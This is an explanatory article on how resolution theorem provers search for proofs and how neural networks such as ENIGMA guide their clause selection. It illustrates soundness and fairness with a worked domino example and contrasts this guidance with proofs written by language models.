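# Neural guidance for resolution theorem provers, and how it differs from proofs written by language models

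## How a resolution prover searches for a proof

Automated theorem proving means finding proofs with computer programs. Neural networks are used for this in two ways. In the first, a resolution prover derives new statements from axioms by fixed logical rules, and a network chooses which derived statement the prover works on next. Every step the prover can take is valid, so a bad choice only wastes time. In the second, a language model writes the proof steps as text. Any of these steps may be wrong, so a person or program has to check them.

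### From sentences to clauses

Resolution provers work in first-order logic, a notation for statements about objects. It has names for objects (ada), function symbols that build further names (mother(ada)), predicates for properties and relations (Person(ada)), connectives such as ¬ ("not"), ∨ ("or") and → ("implies"), and two quantifiers, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there exists"). In this notation "every person has a parent" is

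∀x (Person(x) → ∃y Parent(y, x)).

A statement is a logical consequence of some axioms if it is true under every interpretation of the symbols that makes the axioms true. *Automated Theorem Proving*, a set of course notes from Tallinn University of Technology, illustrates how little the intended meaning matters. "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" imply that Socrates is mortal, and the argument is still valid if "man" means motor car, "mortal" means expensive and "Socrates" means a Corvette. A program can therefore work out what follows from the axioms without understanding the words. But there are generally infinitely many interpretations, so no program can check them all one at a time.

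Provers therefore use proof by contradiction. The program negates the conjecture, adds the negation to the axioms, and tries to show that no interpretation makes all these statements true (logicians call such a set of statements unsatisfiable). If it succeeds, the conjecture is true in every interpretation that makes the axioms true.

Before the search starts, the program rewrites everything as clauses. A literal is an atomic statement such as Person(ada), or its negation. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", with all variables read as "for every". Suppose the axioms are that every person has a parent and that Ada is a person, and the conjecture is that somebody is Ada's parent, ∃z Parent(z, ada). Negating the conjecture gives ∀z ¬Parent(z, ada). In the first axiom, "P implies Q" means the same as "not P, or Q", so the program writes ∀x (¬Person(x) ∨ ∃y Parent(y, x)). That leaves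 the ∃, which has no place in a clause. The program removes it by Skolemization: it replaces y with a new function symbol applied to x, say f(x), which stands for some parent of x without settling which one. The new symbol has to take x as an argument because different people can have different parents. A plain name in its place would make one individual the parent of everybody. With the remaining quantifiers dropped, three clauses are left:

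1. ¬Person(x) ∨ Parent(f(x), x)
2. Person(ada)
3. ¬Parent(z, ada)

Skolemization preserves satisfiability, meaning that some interpretation makes these clauses true exactly when some interpretation makes the original sentences true. That is enough for a search for a contradiction, even though the clauses are not equivalent to the original sentences, which contain no f.

### The resolution rule

*A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (Robinson, 1965) introduced a system of logic designed for computers, with a single rule of inference. Logicians had traditionally kept each step small enough for a person to see its correctness in one act of thought. Robinson pointed out that a machine does not need steps this small. A rule only has to be sound, and an algorithm has to be able to check whether it has been applied correctly.

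Later authors usually split the rule in two, as Chevalier and Kourjieh (2012), in *Automated Synthesis of a Finite Complexity Ordering for Saturation*, do:

- Resolution: from C ∨ A and D ∨ ¬B, derive (C ∨ D)σ, where σ = mgu(A, B).
- Factoring: from C ∨ A ∨ B, derive (C ∨ A)σ, where σ = mgu(A, B).

A and B are atomic statements, and C and D are the remaining parts of the clauses, which may be empty. The two premises of resolution must have no variables in common, so the program first renames any they share. σ is a substitution, a list of terms to put in place of variables, and (C ∨ D)σ is the clause C ∨ D after the replacement. A substitution that makes A and B identical is a unifier of them. Their most general unifier, mgu(A, B), is the least specific one, and every other unifier can be obtained from it by further substitution.

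The validity of resolution is easiest to see when A and B are already the same. If A is false, then C must be true for "C or A" to hold. If A is true, then D must be true for "D or not A" to hold. So "C or D" holds either way. Factoring only merges two literals that the substitution has made identical.

Robinson also gave the algorithm that finds the unifier. It compares the two expressions from left to right until they differ. If one of the differing parts is a variable that does not occur inside the other part, the algorithm replaces that variable with the other part everywhere and starts again. Otherwise there is no unifier and it stops. Each round removes a variable, so the process always ends. For Parent(f(x), x) and Parent(z, ada), it first replaces z with f(x) and then x with ada. Resolving clauses 1 and 3 above therefore gives ¬Person(ada). Resolving that with clause 2 gives the empty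 clause, which has no literals and is a contradiction, so Ada has a parent.

Unification was a big improvement over earlier procedures, such as those of Gilmore and of Davis and Putnam. These first replaced the variables with concrete terms, working up from simple terms to complicated ones, and then tested the results for a contradiction. The number of concrete instances grows enormously. Robinson gives a pair of clauses that such a procedure could not feasibly refute. Resolution derives the empty clause from them in a single step, because one step with the most general unifier covers all the concrete instances at once.

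Another of Robinson's examples, from algebra, is the theorem that an associative operation has a right identity, an element e with a·e = a for every a, if the equations x·a = b and a·y = b always have solutions. The negated conjecture, after Skolemization, is that for every x there is an element k(x) with k(x)·x ≠ k(x). Robinson's refutation adds three clauses. One resolution step on the associativity axiom yields "if b·z = b for one element b, then c·z = c for every c". Combining this with the negated conjecture gives "b·z = b holds for no b and z", which contradicts the assumption that a·y = a has a solution. Robinson chose this example to show that a single resolution step can be hard to take in at a glance.

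Plain resolution is inefficient with equations because it needs the laws of equality as extra axioms, which generate large numbers of useless clauses. Superposition, the extension that the provers E and Vampire use, instead has an inference rule that replaces equals by equals, and an ordering on terms prevents it from replacing simpler terms with more complex ones. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted* (2026) gives a short example in which applying the rule to two copies of the equation f(f(x)) = g(x) yields f(g(x)) = g(f(x)).

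### Soundness, completeness and fairness

*A Theory of Resolution* (Bachmair and Ganzinger, 1997) defines an inference as sound if its conclusion is a logical consequence of its premises. A set of inference rules is refutationally complete if it can derive the empty clause from every contradictory set of clauses. A search is fair if it does not postpone any needed inference forever.

A resolution prover needs a complete set of rules and a fair search. Robinson proved that resolution is complete. In a preliminary version of their chapter in the *Handbook of Automated Reasoning*, Bachmair and Ganzinger proved the more practical result that completeness survives when the prover also simplifies and deletes clauses, provided that the deleted clauses are redundant in a precise sense and the search is fair. *Ordered Resolution Prover*, a later development in the proof assistant Isabelle, formalizes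 the core of the handbook chapter and includes machine-checked proofs that an abstract version of such a prover is sound and complete. Those proofs do not cover the code of real provers, which are far larger than the abstract one.

None of this limits how long a proof takes to find. If the conjecture does not follow from the axioms, the search may never end, and Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can avoid this in all cases. Robinson's example has two clauses, Q(a) and ¬Q(x) ∨ Q(f(x)), which amount to "zero is a number" and "the successor of a number is a number". Resolution derives Q(f(a)), Q(f(f(a))) and so on without end. An unfair prover, such as one that always picks the newest clause, could follow this chain forever and never use two other clauses that contradict each other.

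### The given-clause algorithm

Deriving consequences until the empty clause appears, or until nothing new can be derived, is called saturation. Nearly all saturation provers organise the work with some version of the given-clause algorithm:

1. Put every input clause into the passive set, which holds the clauses still waiting for use. The active set, which holds the clauses that the program has already combined with one another, starts out empty.
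2. Select one clause from the passive set. This is the given clause. If the passive set is empty, stop: no contradiction exists.
3. Simplify the given clause with the help of the active clauses, and discard it if it is redundant. If it is the empty clause, stop: the proof is complete.
4. Use the given clause to simplify the active clauses in turn. Delete those that it makes redundant, and send those that it changes back to the passive set.
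5. Move the given clause to the active set, which is called activating it, and carry out every inference between it and the active clauses, itself included.
6. Simplify the conclusions, discard the redundant ones, add the rest to the passive set, and return to step 2.

At the end of each round, the program has performed every inference among the active clauses. If the passive set is empty, nothing is left to derive, and with a complete set of rules the program can report that the conjecture does not follow. More often, it reaches a limit on time or memory. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) describes a Vampire run as ending with a verdict of theorem or non-theorem or at a limit the user has set, though in some incomplete configurations the program may stop before reaching either.

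The most common kind of redundancy is subsumption, another of Robinson's ideas. A clause C subsumes a clause D if some substitution turns C into a part of D. "Everything is a person" subsumes "Ada is a person or Bo is rich", so the prover can delete the longer clause without losing any contradiction. Such deletions can help more than extra computing power. Robinson took a three-clause problem that Gilmore's program had failed to solve in 21 minutes. He shortened clauses by subsumption and dropped a clause with a literal that nothing could resolve against, which left two clauses whose only resolvent is the empty clause.

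Provers differ in how much work they do on waiting, or passive, clauses. *New Implementation Framework for Saturation-Based Reasoning* (2008) distinguishes two main variants, named after the provers Otter and DISCOUNT. Passive clauses take part in simplification in the Otter variant but not in the DISCOUNT variant. Each round therefore takes less computation in the DISCOUNT variant, but the prover finds some simplifications later.

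Even with all this deletion, the passive set grows very fast. Each newly activated clause can combine with every clause activated before it, so after n rounds the program has tried about n²/2 pairs. Many pairs yield nothing and some yield several clauses, but *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (Suda, 2021) describes the typical growth as roughly quadratic in the size of the active set. *Performance of Clause Selection Heuristics for Saturation-Based Theorem Proving* (Schulz and Möhrmann, 2016) reports that the passive set of the prover E contains about 30 million clauses after 300 seconds.

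The program has to choose one of those millions of clauses, and the rules then determine what follows from it. It makes this choice, called clause selection, in every round, while the other important settings, such as the ordering on terms, usually stay fixed from the start of the run. A perfect selector would pick only clauses that belong to the eventual proof, leaving no search to do. In their survey *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning*, Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues (2024) call clause selection arguably the most important heuristic choice in this kind of proving, and note that even small improvements can have a huge effect. Schulz and Möhrmann measured how far real selectors are from the ideal by calculating the share of selected clauses that ended up in the proof. On some 2,000 non-trivial problems that all four of the methods they compared could solve, the share was low, and the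 methods with a higher share also solved more problems overall.

### Age and weight

Two hand-written rules have dominated clause selection for decades. One selects the oldest clause, which amounts to a breadth-first search and is fair because every clause is eventually selected. The other selects the lightest clause, where weight in its simplest form is the number of symbols. The reasons for preferring light clauses are that the empty clause has no symbols and that small conclusions tend to come from small premises. Short clauses also tend to be general.

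Selecting clauses by weight can be fair in theory, meaning that no heavy clause is passed over for ever in favour of lighter ones. Suda reports a reviewer's observation that there are only finitely many clauses below any given weight, apart from differences in variable names, so a prover that discards subsumed clauses must eventually run out of light ones. This may take far longer than any time limit allows.

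In practice provers keep the passive set in two queues, one sorted by age and one by weight, and alternate between them, for instance taking ten clauses by weight for every one by age. Schulz and Möhrmann tested this by running E on 13,774 problems from TPTP, the standard library of test problems, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. Age alone solved 4,930 and weight alone 5,340, a smaller gap than age's poor reputation among developers would suggest. The gap was much wider on problems made up purely of equations, where age solved 32% and weight 63%. At least one of the two rules solved 6,329 of the full set, but a single run that alternated ten to one solved 7,385.

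So alternation is better than running both rules separately and pooling the results. A likely reason is that many proofs need an occasional long clause, which the weight rule keeps putting off, followed by a run of short ones, which the age rule is slow to reach. The ratio matters little. The prover solved 7,220 problems at two to one and 7,287 at fifteen to one. It solved 8,423 with a heuristic that interleaves five ways of ranking clauses, which Schulz and Möhrmann label "Evolved". They also found that, whatever the heuristic, about 80% of the successes came within the first second. More time alone therefore adds few proofs, which is a good part of the reason for trying to choose clauses better.

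### Scoring clauses and writing text

A neural network can replace these rules or work alongside them. It passes a list of numbers through several layers, each of which multiplies the list by a table of adjustable numbers called parameters. Between layers, it applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. To score a clause C, the prover encodes it as a list of numbers, based for example on its symbols or on the inferences that produced it, and the network returns a single number s(C). Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, turns the scores into probabilities with the formula p(C) = exp(s(C)) / Σ exp(s(D)), where the sum runs over all clauses D in the passive set. A clause that scores one point higher than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Training uses traces of successful runs, which record what was in the passive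 set at each choice and which of those clauses ended up in the proof. Over many traces, a training program repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the proof clauses become more probable. The prover then runs again with the improved network, solves further problems and produces new traces. The labels are imperfect, because a clause that one proof did not use might have been useful in another. The network must also be fast, because Vampire can generate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds. Blaauwbroek and colleagues recall that the first modern networks tried in E were too slow to simply replace the ordinary rules. The networks are therefore kept small. For example, one that Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) trained for Vampire in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* has about a quarter of a million parameters.

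A language model is also a neural network that scores candidates, usually with billions of parameters. Its candidates are tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The network scores every token in the vocabulary given the text so far, and a formula of the same form as Suda's turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A one-page proof takes many hundreds of such rounds. Training starts with a very large body of writing and adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Developers usually go on to reward answers that people or automatic checkers rate highly. This can make correct steps much more likely, but a false line can still be the most probable continuation of a proof. In a resolution prover, every clause in the passive set follows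 from the input, however low its score. A language model's proof is therefore unverified until a checker has accepted it.

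## A small refutation under good and bad guidance

Five clauses are enough to show what the choice of clauses can change in a proof search and what it cannot:

1. ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(x))
2. P(a)
3. ¬P(f(f(a)))
4. ¬Q(x) ∨ Q(g(x))
5. Q(b)

Suppose P(x) means that domino x falls, a is the first domino in a row, and f(x) is the domino after x. Clauses 1 and 2 are axioms. Clause 1 means that every falling domino knocks over the next, and clause 2 means that the first domino falls. Clause 3, the negated conjecture, means that the third domino does not fall. Clauses 4 and 5 describe a second row, which starts at b and is irrelevant to the conjecture.

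### A proof in five activations

Suppose that the prover uses only the resolution rule, with no ordering on terms and no simplification. Good guidance selects the clauses in this order:

| Round | Clause activated | Conclusions added to the passive set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(a) | none |
| 2 | ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(x)) | P(f(a)) and ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(f(x))) |
| 3 | P(f(a)) | P(f(f(a))) |
| 4 | ¬P(f(f(a))) | ¬P(f(a)) |
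| 5 | P(f(f(a))) | the empty clause and P(f(f(f(a)))) |

In round 2, the prover resolves clause 1 with P(a). The unifier replaces x with a, leaving P(f(a)). The prover also resolves clause 1 with itself. It renames the variable in a second copy, giving ¬P(y) ∨ P(f(y)), and replaces y with f(x). P(f(x)) in the first copy then cancels ¬P(f(x)) in the second, leaving ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(f(x))), which means that if a domino falls, the one two places after it falls too. This is true, but the proof does not need it. Factoring adds nothing, because no clause here has two literals of the same sign.

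In round 3 the prover uses clause 1 again, with f(a) in place of x. In round 4 it works backwards from clause 3, reasoning that if the third domino did not fall, neither did the second. In round 5 it resolves P(f(f(a))) with its negation.

Every order of selection takes at least five activations to reach a contradiction. The proof needs clauses 1, 2 and 3, because removing any one of them leaves a set that isn't contradictory. It also needs at least two derived clauses, because no single conclusion drawn from these three directly contradicts any of them.

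Clauses 1 and 3 could have been resolved at the start, but the loop doesn't resolve them until round 4. The *OTTER 3.3 Reference Manual* (McCune, 2003) explains why the prover Otter has such delays. Otter combines two clauses only after selecting both, because otherwise it would draw the same conclusion twice, once for each parent. However, it also compares each new one-literal clause with every clause in the passive set, so it would stop in round 3, when P(f(f(a))) appears while ¬P(f(f(a))) is still in that set.

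### The same clauses under bad guidance

Suppose the guidance selects a Q-clause whenever one is waiting, and prefers those with a single literal. The prover activates Q(b) and then clause 4. Resolving the two gives Q(g(b)), and resolving clause 4 with itself gives ¬Q(x) ∨ Q(g(g(x))), just as clause 1 gave the corresponding P-clause. Next the prover activates Q(g(b)) and derives Q(g(g(b))), then activates that and derives Q(g(g(g(b)))), and so on. Every activation adds another Q-clause to the passive set, so the prover never gets to the P-clauses and runs forever. Every clause it derives follows from clauses 4 and 5, which imply that every domino in the second row falls.

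In *Testing a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover*, Reger, Suda and Voronkov (2017) point out that no finite stretch of a run can show a violation of fairness. Even after a million Q-clauses, the prover might still choose P(a) next. They therefore class unfairness as a performance problem that is extremely hard to detect, not a source of incorrect results.

An ordering on terms can remove this trap. In ordered resolution, as Chevalier and Kourjieh define it, a clause may resolve only on a maximal literal, meaning that no other literal in the clause is larger. The usual orderings place P(x) below P(f(x)), because x occurs inside f(x). Clause 1 can then resolve only on P(f(x)), and clause 4 only on Q(g(x)). Neither clause can resolve with itself, and the whole chain of Q-clauses is ruled out. The step from P(a) to P(f(a)) is ruled out too, so the proof must run backwards, from ¬P(f(f(a))) to ¬P(f(a))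 to ¬P(a), which contradicts P(a). The prover can derive only two clauses before the empty one, so even with the worst guidance it finds the contradiction within seven activations.

Orderings cannot do this for every problem, since first-order logic is undecidable. But orderings and good guidance can partly replace each other. When Chvalovský and colleagues switched Vampire to unordered inference rules, it solved 40.4% of their TPTP problems, compared with 55.3% for the default configuration. The unordered version solved 61.3% with a network trained to guide it.

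Guidance in practice is rarely as bad as the Q-rule, but it can still rank a needed clause far down the passive set. On one TPTP problem, a network trained on that library led Vampire to a proof in about 160 selections, and no clause of the proof ranked much below 50th in the passive set. Chvalovský and colleagues then scored the same clauses with a network trained on problems exported from the proof assistant Rocq. That network ranked the last clause the proof needed about 8,000th.

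### Why no choice of clauses can prove a falsehood

Without clause 3, the remaining four clauses are all true in the interpretation where every domino in both rows falls. Any clause that resolution derives from them is also true in that interpretation. The empty clause is true in no interpretation, so the prover can never derive it, whether the selections come from a trained network, a random-number generator or someone trying to produce a false proof.

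At every point in any run, each clause in the active and passive sets follows from the input clauses, meaning that it is true in every interpretation that makes all the input clauses true. The proof is by induction over the steps of the loop.

At the start, the passive set contains exactly the input clauses, which follow from themselves, and the active set is empty. Suppose that the claim holds up to some point. The prover can then do one of four things:

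- It selects a clause and moves it to the active set. This creates no new clause.
- It draws an inference. The conclusion is true wherever the premises are true, and the premises are true wherever the input is, so the conclusion follows from the input.
- It simplifies a clause. The simpler version follows from the old one together with the clauses used to simplify it, and all of these follow from the input.
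- It deletes a clause. The remaining clauses still follow from the input.

So the claim still holds after the step. If the empty clause ever appears, it follows from the input. No interpretation then makes the whole input true, so the prover's report of a contradiction is correct.

The inference step relies on resolution being sound for clauses with variables. Such a clause is true for all values of its variables, so any substitution produces a special case of it. After the substitution, one of the two opposite literals is the exact negation of the other, and the argument for clauses without variables applies.

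This proof assumes nothing about the selection function except that it returns a clause from the passive set. The proof is about the algorithm, so a programming error in a real prover can still produce a wrong result.

### Where "follows from" is too strong

The induction starts from clauses, so it does not cover the translation into clauses. Skolemization, for instance, preserves only satisfiability. It turns "some domino is red" into Red(c), where c is a new name that could refer to a blue domino. But any interpretation that makes the original sentence true can be extended to make Red(c) true by letting c name a red domino. The course notes from Tallinn University of Technology prove the general case similarly, by defining the new function to give a suitable object for each value of the variables.

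For such steps, only a weaker claim holds: if some interpretation makes the input true, then some interpretation makes all the clauses in the two sets true together. They must be true together because Red(c) and ¬Red(c) are each compatible with "some domino is red", but a prover that added both would create a contradiction. The symbol must also be new. If the axioms already include ¬Red(c), reusing c for the red domino makes a consistent set contradictory.

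The definition of soundness in *Induction and Skolemization in saturation theorem proving* (2021) also requires that derived clauses use only symbols from the starting clauses. Skolemization meets neither requirement, so it has to happen before saturation starts.

Provers introduce new symbols for other reasons too. In *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness*, Schulz (2026) added equations that give short names to the terms in the conjecture, an idea from the equational prover Twee. In the domino example, these would be f(a) = c₁ and f(c₁) = c₂, and the prover can use them to rewrite clause 3 as ¬P(c₂). Neither equation follows from the input, since c₁ could name any domino. But any interpretation of the input can be extended to make both true, by letting c₁ name the second domino and c₂ the third.

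### Restoring fairness

Bad guidance can therefore slow the prover down, and unfair guidance can also make it incomplete, so that it may never find a proof that exists. A simple fix is for the prover to take the oldest waiting clause at every k-th activation and follow the guidance for the rest. In the ten-to-one alternation of weight and age that Schulz uses as a baseline for E, k is 11.

To see that this is fair, suppose that m older clauses are waiting when a clause C enters the passive set. Clauses that arrive later are younger than C, so they don't move it back in the age queue, however many the guidance adds. Each choice by age therefore removes either C or one of the m older clauses, and C is chosen within k(m + 1) further activations.

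With k = 11, the rule that prefers Q-clauses still makes ten choices out of eleven. If the input clauses count as older in the order of the list, the choices by age are as follows:

| Activation | Oldest waiting clause | New conclusions about P |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(x)) | ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(f(x))) |
| 22 | P(a) | P(f(a)) |
| 33 | ¬P(f(f(a))) | ¬P(f(a)) |
| 44 | ¬Q(x) ∨ Q(g(g(x))) | none |
| 55 | ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(f(x))) | P(f(f(a))), ¬P(a) and two longer clauses |
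| 66 | P(f(a)) | P(f(f(f(a)))) |
| 77 | ¬P(f(a)) | the empty clause |

The prover now finds the contradiction at activation 77, where before it ran forever. Otter's shortcut would end this run at activation 33, when ¬P(f(a)) appears and P(f(a)) has not yet been activated. Good guidance needed 5 activations, and selection by age alone would need 8. If only every hundredth choice went by age, the prover would need 700.

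The delay could also be much longer. If a rule derived many Q-clauses early on, they would be ahead of P(f(a)) in the age queue, because P(f(a)) does not exist until activation 22. E's passive set can reach 30 million clauses, and a clause at the back of a queue that long might wait 330 million activations. Fairness guarantees that the prover will eventually find a proof, but not that it will find one within a useful time.

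A prover also does not need to reach every clause to find a contradiction. A search that ignored the second row of dominoes forever would still refute the five clauses, although it would never saturate them. *Abstract Canonical Inference* therefore distinguishes fairness that is enough for completeness from uniform fairness, a stronger kind that saturation can require.

Some guided provers omit the repair. Suda's version of Vampire replaces the usual queues for age and weight with a single queue sorted by the network's score. Age is one of the network's inputs, but the design doesn't force the prover to ever select an old clause with a low score. Under a limit of about ten seconds per problem, that may be a good trade. On the test problems that both versions solved, the guided one needed 5.5 times fewer activations on average than the default.

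### Ranking, discarding and writing clauses

The induction argument applies to a network that ranks clauses. In Suda's design, the network can only choose a clause from the current passive set, so it cannot introduce a statement of its own.

A network that discards clauses can cause the prover to answer "not a theorem" wrongly, because the proof may have depended on a discarded clause. The answer "theorem" is still sound, because if the prover derives a contradiction from the remaining clauses, the full set is contradictory too.

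Hand-written rules for discarding clauses have the same effect. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes one in Prover9, which gives each clause a weight based largely on its length and drops new clauses above a limit. Suppose the weight is the number of predicate, function, constant and variable symbols, and the limit is three. The prover then keeps P(f(a)), ¬P(f(a)) and Q(g(b)), but drops Q(g(g(b))) and ¬Q(x) ∨ Q(g(g(x))). The chain of Q-clauses ends almost at once, so even a prover whose guidance prefers them has to select the P-clauses, and it reaches the contradiction at the eighth activation. With a limit of two, the prover drops every conclusion it draws. The passive set is empty after the five input clauses, and a program that ignored the dropped clauses would wrongly report that the third domino need not fall.

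The right answer in that case is "unknown". Reger and colleagues list several features of Vampire that can make this answer necessary, including preprocessing that removes some premises and a strategy that deletes clauses Vampire is unlikely to reach before the time limit. If the program wrongly treats its search as complete, it may report a theorem as a non-theorem. Learned guidance can filter clauses as well as rank them, as ENIGMA does for E when it evaluates new clauses by their parents.

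The guarantee fails if a network can add clauses to the set without proof. For example, the four clauses that remain without clause 3 are consistent. If a network adds the guess ¬P(f(a)), the prover can derive P(f(a)) from clause 1 and P(a), and so reach a contradiction that the original clauses don't imply.

A prover can safely use a clause that a network has written if it proves the clause first. To do this, it adds the clause's negation to the axioms and looks for a contradiction in a separate run. It can also use the clause only as a hint, without proving it. Otter and E accept lists of hint clauses and prefer derived clauses that match or resemble them. The hints take no part in inferences, so a false hint can only waste time.

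Adding definitions of new symbols is also safe, for the reason given above, and can shorten a search considerably. *The Equational Theories Project* gives an example about an algebraic operation `*`, where adding the definition `s(x) = x*x` to the premises and setting a good weight limit led to a quick proof.

Schulz's experiment lets us compare adding definitions with changing only the ranking. E had 60 seconds of processor time for each of 19,351 problems from TPTP. It solved 8,600 with its ordinary queues, and 9,386 when short names were added for all the variable-free compound terms in the conjecture. It solved 9,010 when it counted each of those terms as a single symbol in weighing clauses, without changing the clauses themselves. So about half of the gain came from ranking alone. Schulz found that the definitions sometimes also took part in inferences that produced useful special cases.

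### Contradictory premises

Even a sound prover shows only that the conjecture follows from the premises, and if the premises contradict each other, everything follows from them. Suppose someone enters clause 3, "the third domino does not fall", as an axiom by mistake. The prover can then derive the empty clause from clauses 1 to 3 whatever the conjecture is, so it can "prove" both that the second row falls and that it does not. Better guidance does not prevent this, and may lead the prover to the contradiction sooner.

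The Tallinn notes recommend checking beforehand that the axioms are consistent by building a model, which is an interpretation that makes them all true. A row in which every domino falls is such a model for clauses 1 and 2. Schulz notes that if the axioms are consistent, every derivation of the empty clause must use at least one clause from the negated conjecture. A finished proof that uses none therefore shows that the axioms are inconsistent. The faulty axiom need not come from the user. Reger and colleagues describe a wrong axiom about absolute values that Vampire itself used to add to some problems.

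Premises can be consistent and still not express what the user meant. *The Equational Theories Project* warns that the way Prover9 and Vampire parse the scope of quantifiers can mislead mathematicians who are not used to it. The prover may then correctly prove a statement the user did not intend.

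## ENIGMA: learned clause selection in the prover E

The first large experiments with learned clause selection used the prover E and problems from the Mizar Mathematical Library. Mizar is a proof assistant, and its library contains tens of thousands of theorems with human-written proofs that Mizar has checked. Josef Urban translated the library into first-order logic, which gave about 57,900 problems for automated provers. By 2015, Urban and Cezary Kaliszyk had proved 56% of them automatically with a range of existing provers.

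### Deep networks in E

*Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (Loos, Irving and colleagues, 2017) reported the first test of deep neural networks as clause selectors inside a prover of this kind. One network turned each waiting clause into a list of numbers, and a second did the same for the negated conjecture. A small third network used both lists to estimate the probability that the clause would appear in the proof.

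The first two networks were tried in three designs. A convolutional network reads a clause as a row of symbols and computes each new value from a window of five neighbouring ones. WaveNet, a design from speech synthesis, spreads its windows wider from layer to layer, so distant symbols can affect each other. A recursive network follows the syntax of the clause and computes the values for each expression from those for its parts.

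The training data came from 91,877 automatic proofs of 32,521 Mizar theorems, with a tenth of the theorems held back for testing. On an equal mix of used and unused clauses, the best WaveNet model classified 81.5% correctly, the best convolutional network 80.3%, and the recursive networks about 78%.

The networks were too slow to replace E's heuristics. E could carry out several hundred inference steps in the time one network needed to score a single clause. Loos and colleagues tested the networks on the 25,361 theorems that had no automatic proof, after another program had selected the axioms most likely to be relevant (premise selection). E proved 458 of these theorems with its ordinary heuristics, but only 383 when a network made every second choice.

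They solved this by splitting the run in two. For the first 20 minutes the network and the ordinary heuristics took turns, and for the last 10 minutes E used the ordinary heuristics alone. By then the active set was likely to contain the clauses that are hard to find, and a fast search could finish the proof. With this arrangement and two versions of premise selection, E proved 1,101 of the hard theorems using the best convolutional network, 63% more than the 674 it proved using its heuristics alone. The paper's text puts the gain at 86%, which does not match its own table. With the most accurate WaveNet model, E proved only 997, because that model was even slower.

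Together, the runs proved 1,866 of the hard theorems, which raised the share of the library with automatic proofs from 56% to 59%. ENIGMA, a rival system for E that appeared in the same month, had raised that share to almost 66% by June 2020.

### The ENIGMA loop

Jakubův and Urban (2017), in *ENIGMA*, started from speed. Their classifier takes about 10 microseconds per clause, roughly as long as E's own heuristics. The method has four steps, which later versions kept:

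1. Run E on many problems. In each successful run, label the activated clauses positive if they are in the final proof and negative if not. Clauses that E never activated get no label.
2. Train a classifier on the labelled clauses from all the runs together.
3. Add a queue to E that ranks waiting clauses by the classifier's output, and let it take turns with E's existing queues.
4. Run E again, add the new proofs to the training data, and go back to step 2.

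In the domino problem, the run that took every eleventh clause by age reached a contradiction at activation 77. Its proof uses the three input clauses about P, together with P(f(a)) and ¬P(f(a)), so these five clauses are labelled as positive examples. The other 72 activated clauses are negative examples, and 71 of them are about the irrelevant second row. Repeating the search with these labels would be quick, but the classifier is only worth training if it also helps on other problems.

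The first ENIGMA described a clause by counting the three-symbol paths down its syntax tree. For example, ¬P(f(f(a))) contains the paths (¬, P, f), (P, f, f) and (f, f, a), once each. Training assigned a number to every path, and the classifier added up the numbers for the paths in a clause. It labelled the clause useful if the sum was positive and useless otherwise, with a weight of 1 for useful clauses and 10 for useless ones. In the best runs, E also added 0.2 for each symbol and then selected the lightest clause. In those runs, a clause labelled useful was selected before one labelled useless unless the useful clause was at least 45 symbols longer.

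Jakubův and Urban tested ENIGMA on 200 algebra problems from a 2016 prover competition, with a limit of 180 seconds per problem. E solved 22 with their chosen strategy, 40 with the classifier alone, and 41 with the best mixture of the two.

The training data contained 6,821 positive and 219,012 negative clauses, so accuracy was a poor measure of the classifier's quality. The classifier labelled 97.6% of the clauses correctly, but labelling every clause negative would have scored 97.0%. It recognised only about an eighth of the positive clauses. Jakubův and Urban then repeated each positive example ten times in the training data, so that missing one counted ten times as much. Accuracy fell to 93%, but the share of positive clauses recognised rose to 82%, and E solved five more of the competition problems.

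Loos and colleagues pointed out that this first version ranked a clause the same way regardless of the conjecture. Later versions add the path counts of the conjecture to those of the clause.

### Trees and recursive networks

*ENIGMA-NG* (Chvalovský, Jakubův and colleagues, 2019) compared the linear classifier with two more flexible ones. The first was a set of 200 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the counts in a clause and outputs a number, and the classifier adds up these numbers. A training method called boosting builds the trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Unlike a linear model, a tree can treat a path as a good sign in one kind of clause and a bad sign in another.

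The other was a recursive network. It has a learned list of 64 numbers for each constant and a small network for each function and predicate symbol. The symbol's network computes the list for an expression from the lists for its arguments. Nobody has to decide in advance which features of a clause to count. E stores the list for every term it has already processed, which roughly doubles the speed.

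The table gives the results for 2,078 Mizar problems, with 10 seconds allowed per problem. Speed is the number of clauses derived, relative to ordinary E, on problems that no version solved.

| Guidance | Speed | Solved by the classifier alone | Solved in equal mixture with E's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| E's own ranking | 100% | – | 1,086 (no classifier) |
| Linear classifier | about 60% | 1,115 | 1,210 |
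| Boosted trees | about 40% | 1,231 | 1,256 |
| Recursive network | 6–7% | 1,167 | 1,197 |

The decision trees best balanced speed with the quality of their clause choices. Used alone, the recursive network beat the linear classifier despite running at about a tenth of the speed, so its choices must have been much better. Even with extra time, at 300 seconds per problem, ordinary E solved only 1,137 problems, fewer than any of the mixtures. The trees tested clause length more often than any other feature, and the old weight rule measures roughly the same thing.

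### Ignoring symbol names

All these classifiers depend on symbol names. If a symbol never appears in the training problems, the classifier has no information about it, and if two problems use the same name for different things, the classifier wrongly learns to treat them alike. In *ENIGMA Anonymous*, Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2020) built two classifiers that ignore names, so renaming every symbol in a problem leaves the search unchanged.

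For the trees, each symbol was replaced by its kind and its number of arguments. P(f(a)) becomes p1(f1(f0)), where p stands for a predicate and f for a function. This loses information. In the domino problem, P(a) and Q(b) both become p1(f0), so the trees must give the relevant row and the irrelevant one the same scores.

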